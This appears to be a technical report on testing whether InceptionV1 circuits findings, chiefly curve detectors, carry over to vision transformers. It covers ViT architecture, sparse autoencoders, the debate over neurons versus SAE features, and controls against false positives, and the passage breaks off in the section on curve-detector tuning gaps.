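# Retesting InceptionV1 Circuits Findings in Vision Transformers

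## The original findings and how vision transformers differ

InceptionV1 is a convolutional neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet, and it set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest. In 2018 Chris Olah began trying to explain neurons through the weights that connect them, and a group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, went on to study InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. They published their results in 2020 and 2021 as the Circuits thread, a series of short articles with expert commentary in the online journal Distill. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, which according to Distill is a large number but one that a group effort could tackle.

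Many newer image models are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into square patches and process them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Some findings from the older networks may carry over to ViTs and others may not, so each needs to be tested.

This report covers four findings about InceptionV1. Curve detectors are neurons that respond to a curved line or boundary at a particular orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies ten of them in an early layer, mixed3b, and finds that together they span all orientations. High-low frequency detectors respond where fine, busy texture on one side meets smooth or blurry texture on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen in mixed3a, the layer just before mixed3b. Branch specialization is the tendency of neurons of one kind to gather in one branch when a layer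 consists of parallel branches. *Branch Specialization* (Voss and colleagues, 2021) reports this for curves and for color in InceptionV1.

Multimodal neurons respond to one subject across photographs, drawings and written words. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found them in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, not in InceptionV1. They studied RN50x4, one of several versions of CLIP's image encoder and a convolutional network of the ResNet type. Its best-known multimodal neuron fires for Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, spiders and the word "spider". The article also shows a person detector from InceptionV1 that responds to photographed faces but barely to drawn ones. The natural baseline for this finding is CLIP's own ResNet, because a comparison with InceptionV1 would change the training task as well as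 the architecture.

### The universality claim

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the thread, makes three claims and labels all of them speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a neural network and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer (a single neuron is the simplest case). The second is that weights connect features into circuits, and that a patient reader can recover an algorithm from those weights. The third is universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

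"Zoom In" offers little evidence for universality and calls that evidence anecdotal. It shows curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. It also reports a couple of low-level features in InceptionV3, in models trained on the scene photographs of Places365 instead of ImageNet, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch for the essay. According to the essay, a proper demonstration would first characterize several features closely and then establish that the same features form in many models. Correlation between neurons would not be enough, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could be correlated even though they detect different things. Showing that circuits are universal would be harder still, because it would require finding matching features in several successive layers of each model, and then the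 same pattern of weights between them.

The 2020 observations are also limited because all of the networks are convolutional and both datasets consist of photographs. Convolution itself or photographs might favour curve detectors, and studying those networks more carefully could not rule out either possibility.

Olah and colleagues thought circuits research could survive without universality, but that the answer would determine which kind of research was worth doing. In the strongest case, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and recognize those features in each new model. If universality were mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of models especially important to society "and hope they stop changing every year". They also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and researchers must learn others afresh. The move from convolutional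 networks to ViTs is the sort of change they were worried about.

They also asked whether brains might share these features. Biologists already believed that curve detectors exist in animals, so finding a feature first in an artificial network and only later in a living one would be stronger evidence. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. In 2026 the Bernstein Network, a computational neuroscience organization, reported visual neurons whose receptive fields have two parts, each tuned to a different spatial frequency. The resemblance is suggestive but loose, because one part of such a cell responds to texture and the other only to precisely arranged patterns, whereas the InceptionV1 detectors combine general high-frequency and low-frequency texture.

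### Convolution and the Inception block

A convolutional layer slides a small window across its input. At each position it multiplies the values under the window by a set of weights, sums the products and, in InceptionV1, sets any negative result to zero. The weights are the same at every position, so one set of weights produces a map of responses. In the Circuits papers, a "neuron" is one of these maps. The layer mixed3b has 480 neurons, each with a value at every point of a 28 by 28 grid.

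This design builds in two assumptions about images: that nearby pixels belong together, since a window never covers distant ones, and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, since the same weights are used at every position. If a curve moves across the picture, the response moves with it, and the network does not have to learn this in training.

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the original image that can influence it. It starts small and grows with depth, because each unit takes input from a window of units in the layer below, and each of those has its own window. Calculated from the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list, the receptive field of a unit in mixed3b is a square at most 91 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. That is large enough to contain a substantial section of the curves in question, which have a radius of around 60 pixels.

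Most of InceptionV1 consists of nine Inception blocks. Each block sends its input down four parallel branches: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, a 5×5 convolution, and a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood. Larger convolutions need more computation, so a 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels before the 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions. Another 1×1 convolution follows the pooling step. The block then concatenates the four outputs. In mixed3b, the branches contribute 128, 192, 96 and 64 neurons respectively. No branch can use the others' results until the outputs are joined, which makes it possible to observe branch specialization.

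### One image through a vision transformer

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) built the ViT by changing the language transformer as little as they could. Their model ViT-B/16 ("B" for Base, 16 for the width of a patch in pixels) is a convenient example.

A 224 by 224 image yields a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 color values, and a single learned matrix turns these into a vector, also of length 768. Each patch is now a token. The model puts one extra token at the front, the class token, whose final state summarizes the whole image. It then adds to each token a learned position embedding, which depends only on the token's place in the sequence. These embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start of training, but by the end neighbouring patches have similar position embeddings, and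 rows and columns are visible in the pattern of similarities.

The 197 tokens then pass through twelve layers, each with an attention step and an MLP step. Attention moves information between tokens. Each of the twelve attention heads in a layer computes three vectors of length 64 from every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right),$$

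where the softmax makes the weights for each token positive and gives them a sum of one. The head's output for token $i$ is the average of all the values $v_j$ under those weights, and a further matrix combines the twelve outputs. The MLP step, by contrast, treats each token on its own. It expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinearity and compresses the result back to 768.

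Neither step overwrites its input. With $z$ for the tokens and LN for a normalization,

$$z' = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'.$$

The running sum is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

The word "neuron" is ambiguous in a vision transformer. The MLP hidden units are the most similar to InceptionV1's neurons, since each has its own nonlinearity. ViT-B/16 has 3,072 of them in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 in total. Researchers sometimes also examine individual coordinates of the 768-dimensional residual stream. These have no nonlinearity, so there is much less reason to expect a feature to line up with one of them. It is hard to interpret a report that a ViT "has no curve neurons" without knowing which units the researchers examined.

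### Labels, captions or images alone

The same architecture can learn from quite different signals. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their vision transformers on labelled images, as was done for InceptionV1, but their larger dataset had 303 million images, compared with ImageNet's 1.3 million.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts. One encoder turns each image into a vector and another does the same for each text. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairings and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. With their batch size of 32,768, each batch has more than a billion false pairings. They trained five ResNet image encoders and three ViTs this way, and the shared data and objective make CLIP unusually useful for comparing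 architectures. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the ResNets also contain a transformer component, a final attention layer that pools the image into one vector.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 without labels or captions. A student network learned to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. In one part of the objective, the two networks receive different crops of the same image. In the other, the student must match the teacher's output at patches hidden only from the student. Two details of this setup matter for universality. The team chose most of the 142 million training images for their similarity to existing collections, including ImageNet, so DINOv2's training images are less independent of InceptionV1's than the absence of labels suggests. The smaller DINOv2 models also learned by imitating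 the largest one, so finding a feature in two sizes of DINOv2 is weaker evidence than finding it in two networks that learned separately.

### Differences that affect a retest

ViTs apply the same patch matrix and MLPs to every patch, but their patches do not overlap as a convolution's windows do. Shifting an image by 16 pixels moves each patch's content intact to the next patch, while shifting it by five changes every patch. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) documents a first-layer ViT feature that detects L-shaped corners only when they are well aligned with the patch grid. The feature does not respond when a corner is split across several patches. Tests with drawn stimuli therefore have to vary the stimuli's position relative to the grid, or a feature may seem absent because of where the drawing was placed.

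The patch grid makes curves particularly hard to detect. Within a 16-pixel patch, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels deviates from a straight line by only about half a pixel, so it is hard to distinguish from a line using that patch alone. A ViT that detects curves of this size therefore has to combine information from several patches, which it can only do through attention.

Attention also doesn't have to combine neighbouring patches. Every head can reach the whole image from the first layer on, and the model has to learn all spatial relations between patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already attended to most of the image, while others kept to a small area. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured the average distance over which each head attends, across 5,000 images, and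 found the same mixture in ViTs trained on 300 million images. It also found that two large ViTs trained only on ImageNet did not develop local heads in their early layers and performed much worse. So if a large ViT trained only on ImageNet lacks some early-vision feature, the shortage of data is as plausible an explanation as the architecture.

Similar layers also sit at different relative depths in the two architectures. Raghu and colleagues compared whole layers with centered kernel alignment, a score for how similarly two layers arrange the same set of images. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT's. Early and late layers were far more alike within the ViT than within the ResNet. Residual connections seem to be the main reason, since removing them at one block made the layers before and after it dissimilar. A feature from the first third of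 a convolutional network may therefore appear earlier in a ViT and persist through many layers, which is a reason to search all of them. However, the score doesn't measure individual features. Rotating a layer's activations leaves it unchanged, so two layers can match closely even if one has curve neurons and the other has none.

Position embeddings can make a ViT unit's response depend on where a stimulus appears as well as on what it shows. *Interpreting vision transformers* found early-layer features that respond to a particular row, column or patch of the image.

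Finally, a ViT has no parallel convolutional branches, so it has no counterpart to the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream and add their results back to it. Voss and colleagues argued, however, that the blocks of a residual network can act as implicit branches, because each adds its output to a common sum. They therefore predicted that the residual stream would be unusually polysemantic.

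### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues gave the example of a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are a serious obstacle to interpreting circuits, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, one weight stands for 25 possible relationships.

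Their explanation was superposition. In one middle layer of InceptionV1 they found a clean car detector, but in the next layer the network had spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons if a little interference between them is acceptable. The interference does little harm when the features rarely occur together, as with cars and dogs.

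ViTs appear to have this problem more severely than convolutional networks, and a neuron-by-neuron search could then miss a feature that is present as a direction across many neurons. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the TopK version, with $x$ for the activation vector of one token (768 numbers in ViT-B/16),

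$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The SAE subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the input $x$ and multiplies the result by the encoder matrix, which gives one score for each entry in the dictionary. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero, which gives $z$. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the model's activation space. The SAE multiplies each column by its score in $z$, sums the results, and adds back the offset to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Because so few entries can be active at once, each tends to represent one recognizable pattern. The entries are the SAE features, and the numbers in $z$ are their activations.

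There is decent evidence that this helps in ViTs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a study in which the researchers rated 640 visualizations per layer without knowing which showed SAE features and which showed raw neurons, and a similar study with 16 people from outside the field. Both groups found the SAE features easier to interpret than the neurons at every layer.

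An SAE can still fail to isolate a feature. Its user chooses the dictionary size and $k$, and there is no consensus on good values for images. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit for this kind of research, includes SAEs with 49,152 features for models of ViT-Base size. In one CLIP ViT, the SAEs without a fixed $k$ needed 500 or more active features per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token in a small language model. The TopK versions, with $k$ at 64 or 128, still contained polysemantic features. If a curve detector is missing from such a dictionary, the SAE may have blended it with something else.

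The original Circuits work mostly described single neurons, but InceptionV1 has superposition too, and researchers have since applied SAEs to it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) studies the early layers, and *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) studies the later ones. Comparing SAE features from a ViT with the neurons described in 2020 confuses differences between the networks with differences between the methods. Comparing SAE features from both networks is fairer, but the results still depend on how the SAEs were trained. Gorton trained SAEs on only one branch of each Inception block, the 3×3 branch in mixed3a and the 5×5 branch in mixed3b, so they cannot reveal a feature spread across several branches.

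## Deciding what would count as the same feature

ViT-B/16 has 36,864 MLP neurons, and an SAE can supply tens of thousands of features for each layer. With so many units, some will resemble curve detectors by chance. Anyone retesting the InceptionV1 findings therefore has to decide, before searching, what a unit must do to qualify and which results would count as a failure.

Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, so it has a single value at each position in an image. For a curve detector, that value is high when there is a curve near one particular orientation. They don't count units that respond to circles, spirals or S-curves as curve detectors, because those units use curves to detect something larger. They also exclude units that respond to straight lines or sharp corners. Without these exclusions, the test would be far too easy to pass.

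### Seven arguments and how they transfer

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 really detect curves. None of the arguments is specific to curves, so the same list works for high-low frequency detectors if the drawings are changed.

| Argument | Evidence in InceptionV1 | In a ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Images optimized to excite a unit reliably contain curves | Needs a substitute: pairs of images that differ only in the curve |
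| Dataset examples | The photographs that excite a unit most contain curves at the expected orientation | Carries over |
| Synthetic stimuli | Drawn curves excite a unit near one orientation; straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly | Carries over, with drawings at several offsets from the patch grid |
| Joint tuning | As an image rotates, one unit fades and the next takes over, around the full circle | Carries over, with the same offsets |
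| Implementation | The weights build curves from lines and simpler curves | Needs a substitute: interventions on earlier features |
| Downstream use | Later units for circles, spirals and 3D curvature draw on the curve detectors | Needs a substitute: removing the feature and measuring later ones |
| Handwritten circuit | Weights set by hand produce similar detectors | Needs a substitute: a formula that stands in for the feature |

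Dataset examples can also be used with ViTs, but they are harder to interpret. In InceptionV1, a researcher can crop a photograph to the unit's receptive field and know that whatever activated the unit is inside the crop. In a ViT, attention can bring in information from any patch, so the patch with the highest activation may not contain the cause. A researcher can do a simple check by blanking out the rest of the image and measuring the response again.

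Rotating a square image by 90 degrees maps the patch grid onto itself, but rotating it by 30 degrees changes how the grid divides a curve into patches. A ViT unit's tuning curve can therefore have bumps caused by the grid, so the test should average over several positions.

Feature visualization starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a unit's activation. Olah and colleagues treat the result as causal evidence, since the procedure adds everything in the image to excite the unit. The method relies on gradients, which estimate how a small change to each pixel would change the activation. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes ViT gradients as noisy because attention and normalization disrupt them. It also describes optimized images as less effective than real top-activating images, and as harder to interpret in ViTs. The noisy gradients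 probably contribute to this. Attention may also contribute, since the optimizer can alter any patch in the image to excite a ViT unit, whereas only a 91-pixel square can affect a unit in mixed3b.

A muddled visualization is therefore poor evidence that a ViT lacks a feature. Edited images are a better way to test what causes a response. A researcher can straighten a curve in a picture, leave everything else alone, and compare the responses to the two versions.

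The last three arguments in the table depend on weights that a person can read. In InceptionV1, a fixed 5×5 grid of weights joins an earlier curve detector to a later one, and the shape of the curve is visible in it. A ViT has no such grid, because attention recomputes for every image how much each patch draws on the others. One can still multiply out the weights between two features that share the residual stream, but Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that two features can have a large weight between them even if they never interact on real data. In the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such weights went unused across millions of tokens. A retest in a ViT therefore has to change or remove an earlier feature and measure what happens to later ones, which may be several layers later.

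The handwritten circuit would be the hardest to reproduce, because someone would have to set attention weights by hand as well. A simpler version is to write a formula that predicts the feature's activation from the curves in a drawing, replace the real activations with the formula's values, and check whether the later layers behave as before.

### Four separate claims

The 2020 article on curve detectors splits the statement that a neuron detects curves into four claims, and scoring a ViT on each claim separately is helpful.

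Causality means the neuron responds to the curve itself, not to something that tends to accompany curves. Many of the photographs that most excite one of the InceptionV1 neurons show clocks, so these photographs alone can't rule out that it detects clocks. Generality means the neuron responds to a wide range of curves, with different radii and regardless of color, brightness or texture. Purity means it has no unrelated second function. Family means the neurons together span all orientations.

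A ViT unit could easily meet some of these criteria and fail others. For example, position embeddings could realistically lead a unit to respond to upward curves only in the top row of patches, which would satisfy causality but not generality. Purity is easy to overestimate because the strongest activations are usually the cleanest, and a second function may appear only among the weaker ones. To test purity, a researcher should classify images from the whole range of activations without knowing how strongly each one activated the unit.

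Testing the family claim requires a rule about which layers the members can come from. Olah and colleagues define a family as a set of features in one layer. A ViT carries early features forward through many layers, so picking the best unit for each orientation from anywhere in the network could produce a full set of orientation detectors that no single layer contains.

The original neurons are imperfect too. They respond partly to straight edges at the right orientation, and a barely visible change to a drawn curve can shift their response sharply. They also don't cover every orientation, though units tuned to two orientations help fill the gaps. Since a ViT shouldn't be held to a higher standard than InceptionV1, it is reasonable to say it has the same feature if a set of units from one layer satisfies all four claims about as well as the mixed3b neurons do on the same stimuli. Evidence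 about implementation and downstream use then supports the stronger claim that the two networks also build and use the feature in the same way.

### Choosing the unit

An attention head is a poor candidate for a feature because it outputs a vector of 64 numbers for each token, while a feature has a single number. Heads matter more as parts of a circuit, where they combine the pieces of a curve that crosses several patches.

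MLP neurons, the units most like InceptionV1's, are a better choice. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. A researcher can therefore study both what activates the neuron and what it adds to the stream. Neurons also come with the model, so there is no second network to train and no dictionary size to choose.

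A direction in the residual stream can be any weighted sum of its 768 coordinates, so the researcher needs a way to pick one. A common choice is a probe, a weighted sum fitted to predict a label such as the orientation of a drawn curve. If a well-designed probe fails, the layer probably doesn't contain the information as a weighted sum of its coordinates. Success is less informative, because the probe may have combined information that the model itself never combines.

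An SAE feature is also a direction, but the SAE finds it without labels. A large part of the appeal is that the researcher does not have to know in advance what to look for. According to Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, researchers first hoped that neurons and attention heads could be the basic units, and turned to SAEs because so many of them were polysemantic.

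### The design of the residual replacement study

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses features from TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream at every layer of three models: a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP's ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 model with 14-pixel patches. The researchers tried a range of dictionary sizes and values of $k$, then chose SAEs that left less than 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Deeper layers generally needed more active features or a larger dictionary to reach that level.

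All of these SAEs, including the ones for CLIP and DINOv2, were trained on ImageNet photographs. This makes the three models easier to compare, but CLIP's dictionary could lack features for things that CLIP learned from captioned web images and that rarely appear in ImageNet. A feature could also lie in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

To show what a feature responds to, the researchers displayed the individual patches that activated it most, along with whole images and their class labels. Whole images were often uninformative for early layers, where a feature may fire in a single patch.

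In the blind comparison, SAE features scored higher than raw neurons at every layer. Raters answered "yes" (1), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0) to whether each visualization was interpretable. The 16 outside raters were students with no background in this kind of research, and each spent about two hours on the task. Scores were generally lowest in the middle layers, where features often represented abstract things such as vanishing points or the gap between two objects.

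The researchers then annotated 200 features per layer across the three models, about 6,600 in total, and checked one another's interpretations. They sorted the features into eleven categories, such as color, texture and object. Their "line" category includes both straight and curved structures, so counting a model's curve detectors requires a separate test with drawn curves.

The ratings are good evidence that people can make sense of SAE features in ViTs, but they don't show that SAEs are better than MLP neurons. The "raw neurons" in the comparison appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, since that is where the SAEs take their input, and there was little reason to expect those to be interpretable.

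### Problems with relying on SAEs

SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features if they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They paired the features to make the overall match as close as possible, and called a feature shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features were interpretable, so a single SAE can miss features worth finding.

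These percentages come from language models and may differ in ViTs. There is still reason for caution, because TopK SAEs, the kind used in the residual replacement study, were less stable than an older type, and larger dictionaries overlapped less. If two SAEs trained on the same ViT share only some of their features, an InceptionV1 SAE feature with no counterpart in a ViT might be missing because of the seed rather than the architecture. The baseline for comparisons across architectures is therefore the overlap between seeds within one model.

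The problem looks less severe in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and were concentrated in regions of activation space that did reappear from run to run. Curves are common in photographs, so a curve feature has a fair chance of being stable. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable SAEs by pooling features from several seeds.

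Dictionary size causes a different problem. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes on the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others mostly repeated what it already had, and some of those were combinations of features. They give the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each color and shape. A larger one may learn nine, such as "blue square", because then only one feature has to be active at a time instead of two.

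Something similar could happen to curves. A large SAE might have separate features for a dark curve on a light background and a light curve on a dark one, and each would fail the generality test even if the ViT represents curves regardless of contrast. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. For a retest, reporting the results for every size is better, because choosing the size that produces the nicest curve detectors would bias the result.

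The most awkward criticism for this topic concerns continuous properties, such as the orientation of a curve. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an SAE can represent such a property. A small group of features can act as shared coordinates for the whole range, or many features can each cover a small region. In practice they found an inefficient mixture of the two, which they call dilution. The interpretability company Goodfire gives temperature as an example in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, its plain account of the same work. One feature responds to cold weather, another to extreme heat, and no single feature represents the whole scale.

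A small calculation shows why this matters for curve detectors. Suppose that a ViT stores the orientation $\theta$ of a curve as a point on a circle, using only two perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$:

$$x = r(\cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, v).$$

Here $r$ is the strength of the curve. An SAE feature that points at angle $\varphi$ in the same plane gets the score

$$x \cdot (\cos\varphi\, u + \sin\varphi\, v) = r\cos(\theta - \varphi),$$

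which is highest when the curve's orientation matches $\varphi$. If the SAE has ten such features, evenly spaced, and keeps only the highest score, each of them will be active over 36 degrees. The researcher sees ten tidy curve detectors that cover the full circle, just as in mixed3b. With twenty features there would be twenty detectors. The network itself has neither ten nor twenty; it has a two-dimensional representation of orientation, which the SAE has cut into pieces.

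A ring of SAE features is good evidence that a ViT represents the orientation of curves, but weaker evidence that it contains a family of separate detectors. This doubt doesn't arise for the original ten curve detectors in InceptionV1, because they are neurons in the network itself. For a ViT, it helps to check whether the number of detectors grows with the size of the SAE dictionary, and whether any MLP neurons have the same tuning.

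### The case for single neurons

Several researchers argued in 2026 that the field gave up on neurons too early. One of them, Nick Cammarata, led the original work on curve detectors and now regards the best-known example of superposition in InceptionV1 as a mistake. The network seemed to store its car feature across a set of dog neurons, but according to Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, no later neuron uses that combination. Cammarata attributes the confusing late layers of InceptionV1 to flaws in its architecture. In a version with more recent improvements, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

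The essay makes a similar case for language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers are rough, since they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. Results were similar in larger models such as Kimi K3.

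Other work supports this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons described language models as sparsely as SAEs did. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active experts of one Qwen model for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open language models. The share of neurons needed to stay within that limit fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

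In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Rarely contributing unrelated concepts at the same time is a weaker property than purity in the curve detector article. For example, one neuron they describe in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a question about who wrote one of the Gospels. These inputs have little else in common, so a visual neuron that behaved this way would fail a purity test based on the images that excite it.

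These figures all come from InceptionV1 variants and language models, and there are reasons to doubt that they transfer neatly to ViTs. Llama and Qwen models use gated neurons, which multiply two learned quantities together, while each neuron in ViT-B/16 has a single input sum. ViT-B/16 also has about 86 million parameters, fewer than any model in inneratom-ai's comparison, where smaller models needed a larger share of their neurons.

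Even so, given the neuron results, a careful retest should include MLP neurons as well as SAE features. Checking every MLP neuron with a set of drawn curves takes little compute, and a positive result would avoid the objections about seeds, dictionary size and fragmentation. If only SAE features pass, the researcher still has to deal with those objections. If neither neurons nor SAE features pass, the case that the feature is absent is much stronger than it would be from testing only one kind of unit.

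### False absences and false presences

A test can miss a feature that the model has. The drawings may be the wrong size or line up poorly with the patch grid, the search may skip the right layer, or the SAE may have split or dropped the feature. The best protection is to run the whole procedure on InceptionV1 first, as a positive control, and check whether it recovers the known curve detectors. If it doesn't, failure on a ViT means very little. Training several SAEs with different seeds and sizes reduces the risk that a single training run happens to split or miss the feature. Gorton's SAEs found additional curve detectors even in InceptionV1, so a short list from one method may be incomplete.

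The opposite error is at least as easy to make. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the photographs' emotional content, because it hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. Searching an SAE dictionary carries the same risk. If a feature with no real preference for curves has a one in 1,000 chance of passing the test, a dictionary of 49,152 features will produce about 49 false curve detectors.

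The researcher picks candidate units using one set of curves, then tests them on held-out curves with different radii, colors and positions, and on photographs not used in the selection. Most units that passed the first test by luck will fail the second. Reporting the tuning curves from the first set would exaggerate the result, since the researcher chose those units because they did well on it.

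An untrained network is a useful control for a different error, which is crediting training with results that random weights would also produce. Méloux and colleagues point out that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Photographs have their own structure, and a random filter over a patch will respond more to some orientations than to others. To measure how much training contributes, the researcher should build a ViT of the same shape with random weights, train a new SAE on it and apply the same criteria. Clearly more units should pass in the trained model, or they should pass by a wider margin.

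Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives. For a curve detector in a ViT, the obvious alternative is a line detector, because a 60-pixel curve is almost straight within one patch. Mirror images can distinguish them. An arch and its upside-down counterpart have the same tangent at their midpoint, so a line detector centered there should respond about equally to both, while a curve detector should respond much more strongly to one. The drawings should be thin lines, or filled shapes in both contrasts. Otherwise, a unit that responds only to which side of an edge is darker could also pass.

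## Testing for curve detectors

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b are probably the most closely studied neurons in InceptionV1. The researchers expected to spend a week on them but spent months. Their 2020 article concentrates on one neuron, 3b:379, because some experiments required a lot of manual work.

### How the original neurons behave

Neuron 3b:379 fires in about 11% of cases across ImageNet. Most of these activations are weak, and strong ones are exponentially rarer. The strongest come from images with a clear curve at the neuron's preferred orientation. Weaker ones tend to come from curves that are too flat or slightly off-orientation. When the neuron is just short of firing, the image usually contains a straight line or no curve at all. Its input is most negative for curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

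Cammarata checked this by sorting more than 800 images into four groups without knowing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The groups were curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off, and images with no curve. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each activation level. The groups separated cleanly by activation.

A simple count would still make the neuron look bad. Weak activations vastly outnumber strong ones, so most of the images that activate 3b:379 at all don't contain an obvious curve. The researchers therefore also weighted images by activation. If $a$ is the activation and $p(a)$ is how often it occurs, the share of the neuron's total output that comes from curves is

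$$\frac{\int a\,p(a)\,P(\text{curve}\mid a)\,da}{\int a\,p(a)\,da}.$$

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55%. The true figure is probably higher, because many of the images Cammarata marked as having no curve turned out to contain a faint one. Even so, a ViT feature would need to be only modestly pure to meet this standard.

Drawn curves gave much clearer results. The researchers varied the orientation and radius, and the most effective drawings raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Changing the color or filling in the shape made little difference. They also drew sharp angles and gradually rounded them off. The strongest response rose at each step, which is good evidence that the neurons respond to the bend and not only to a line with the right tangent.

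### Gaps and echoes

A radial tuning curve plots a unit's activation as distance from the center of a circle, in the direction that represents the orientation of the drawn curve. The plot for a unit tuned to a narrow range of orientations looks like a petal. The ten petals from mixed3b leave two large gaps near the top of the circle and smaller ones near the bottom. Double curve detectors, which are neurons that respond to curves at two different orientations, help fill these gaps.

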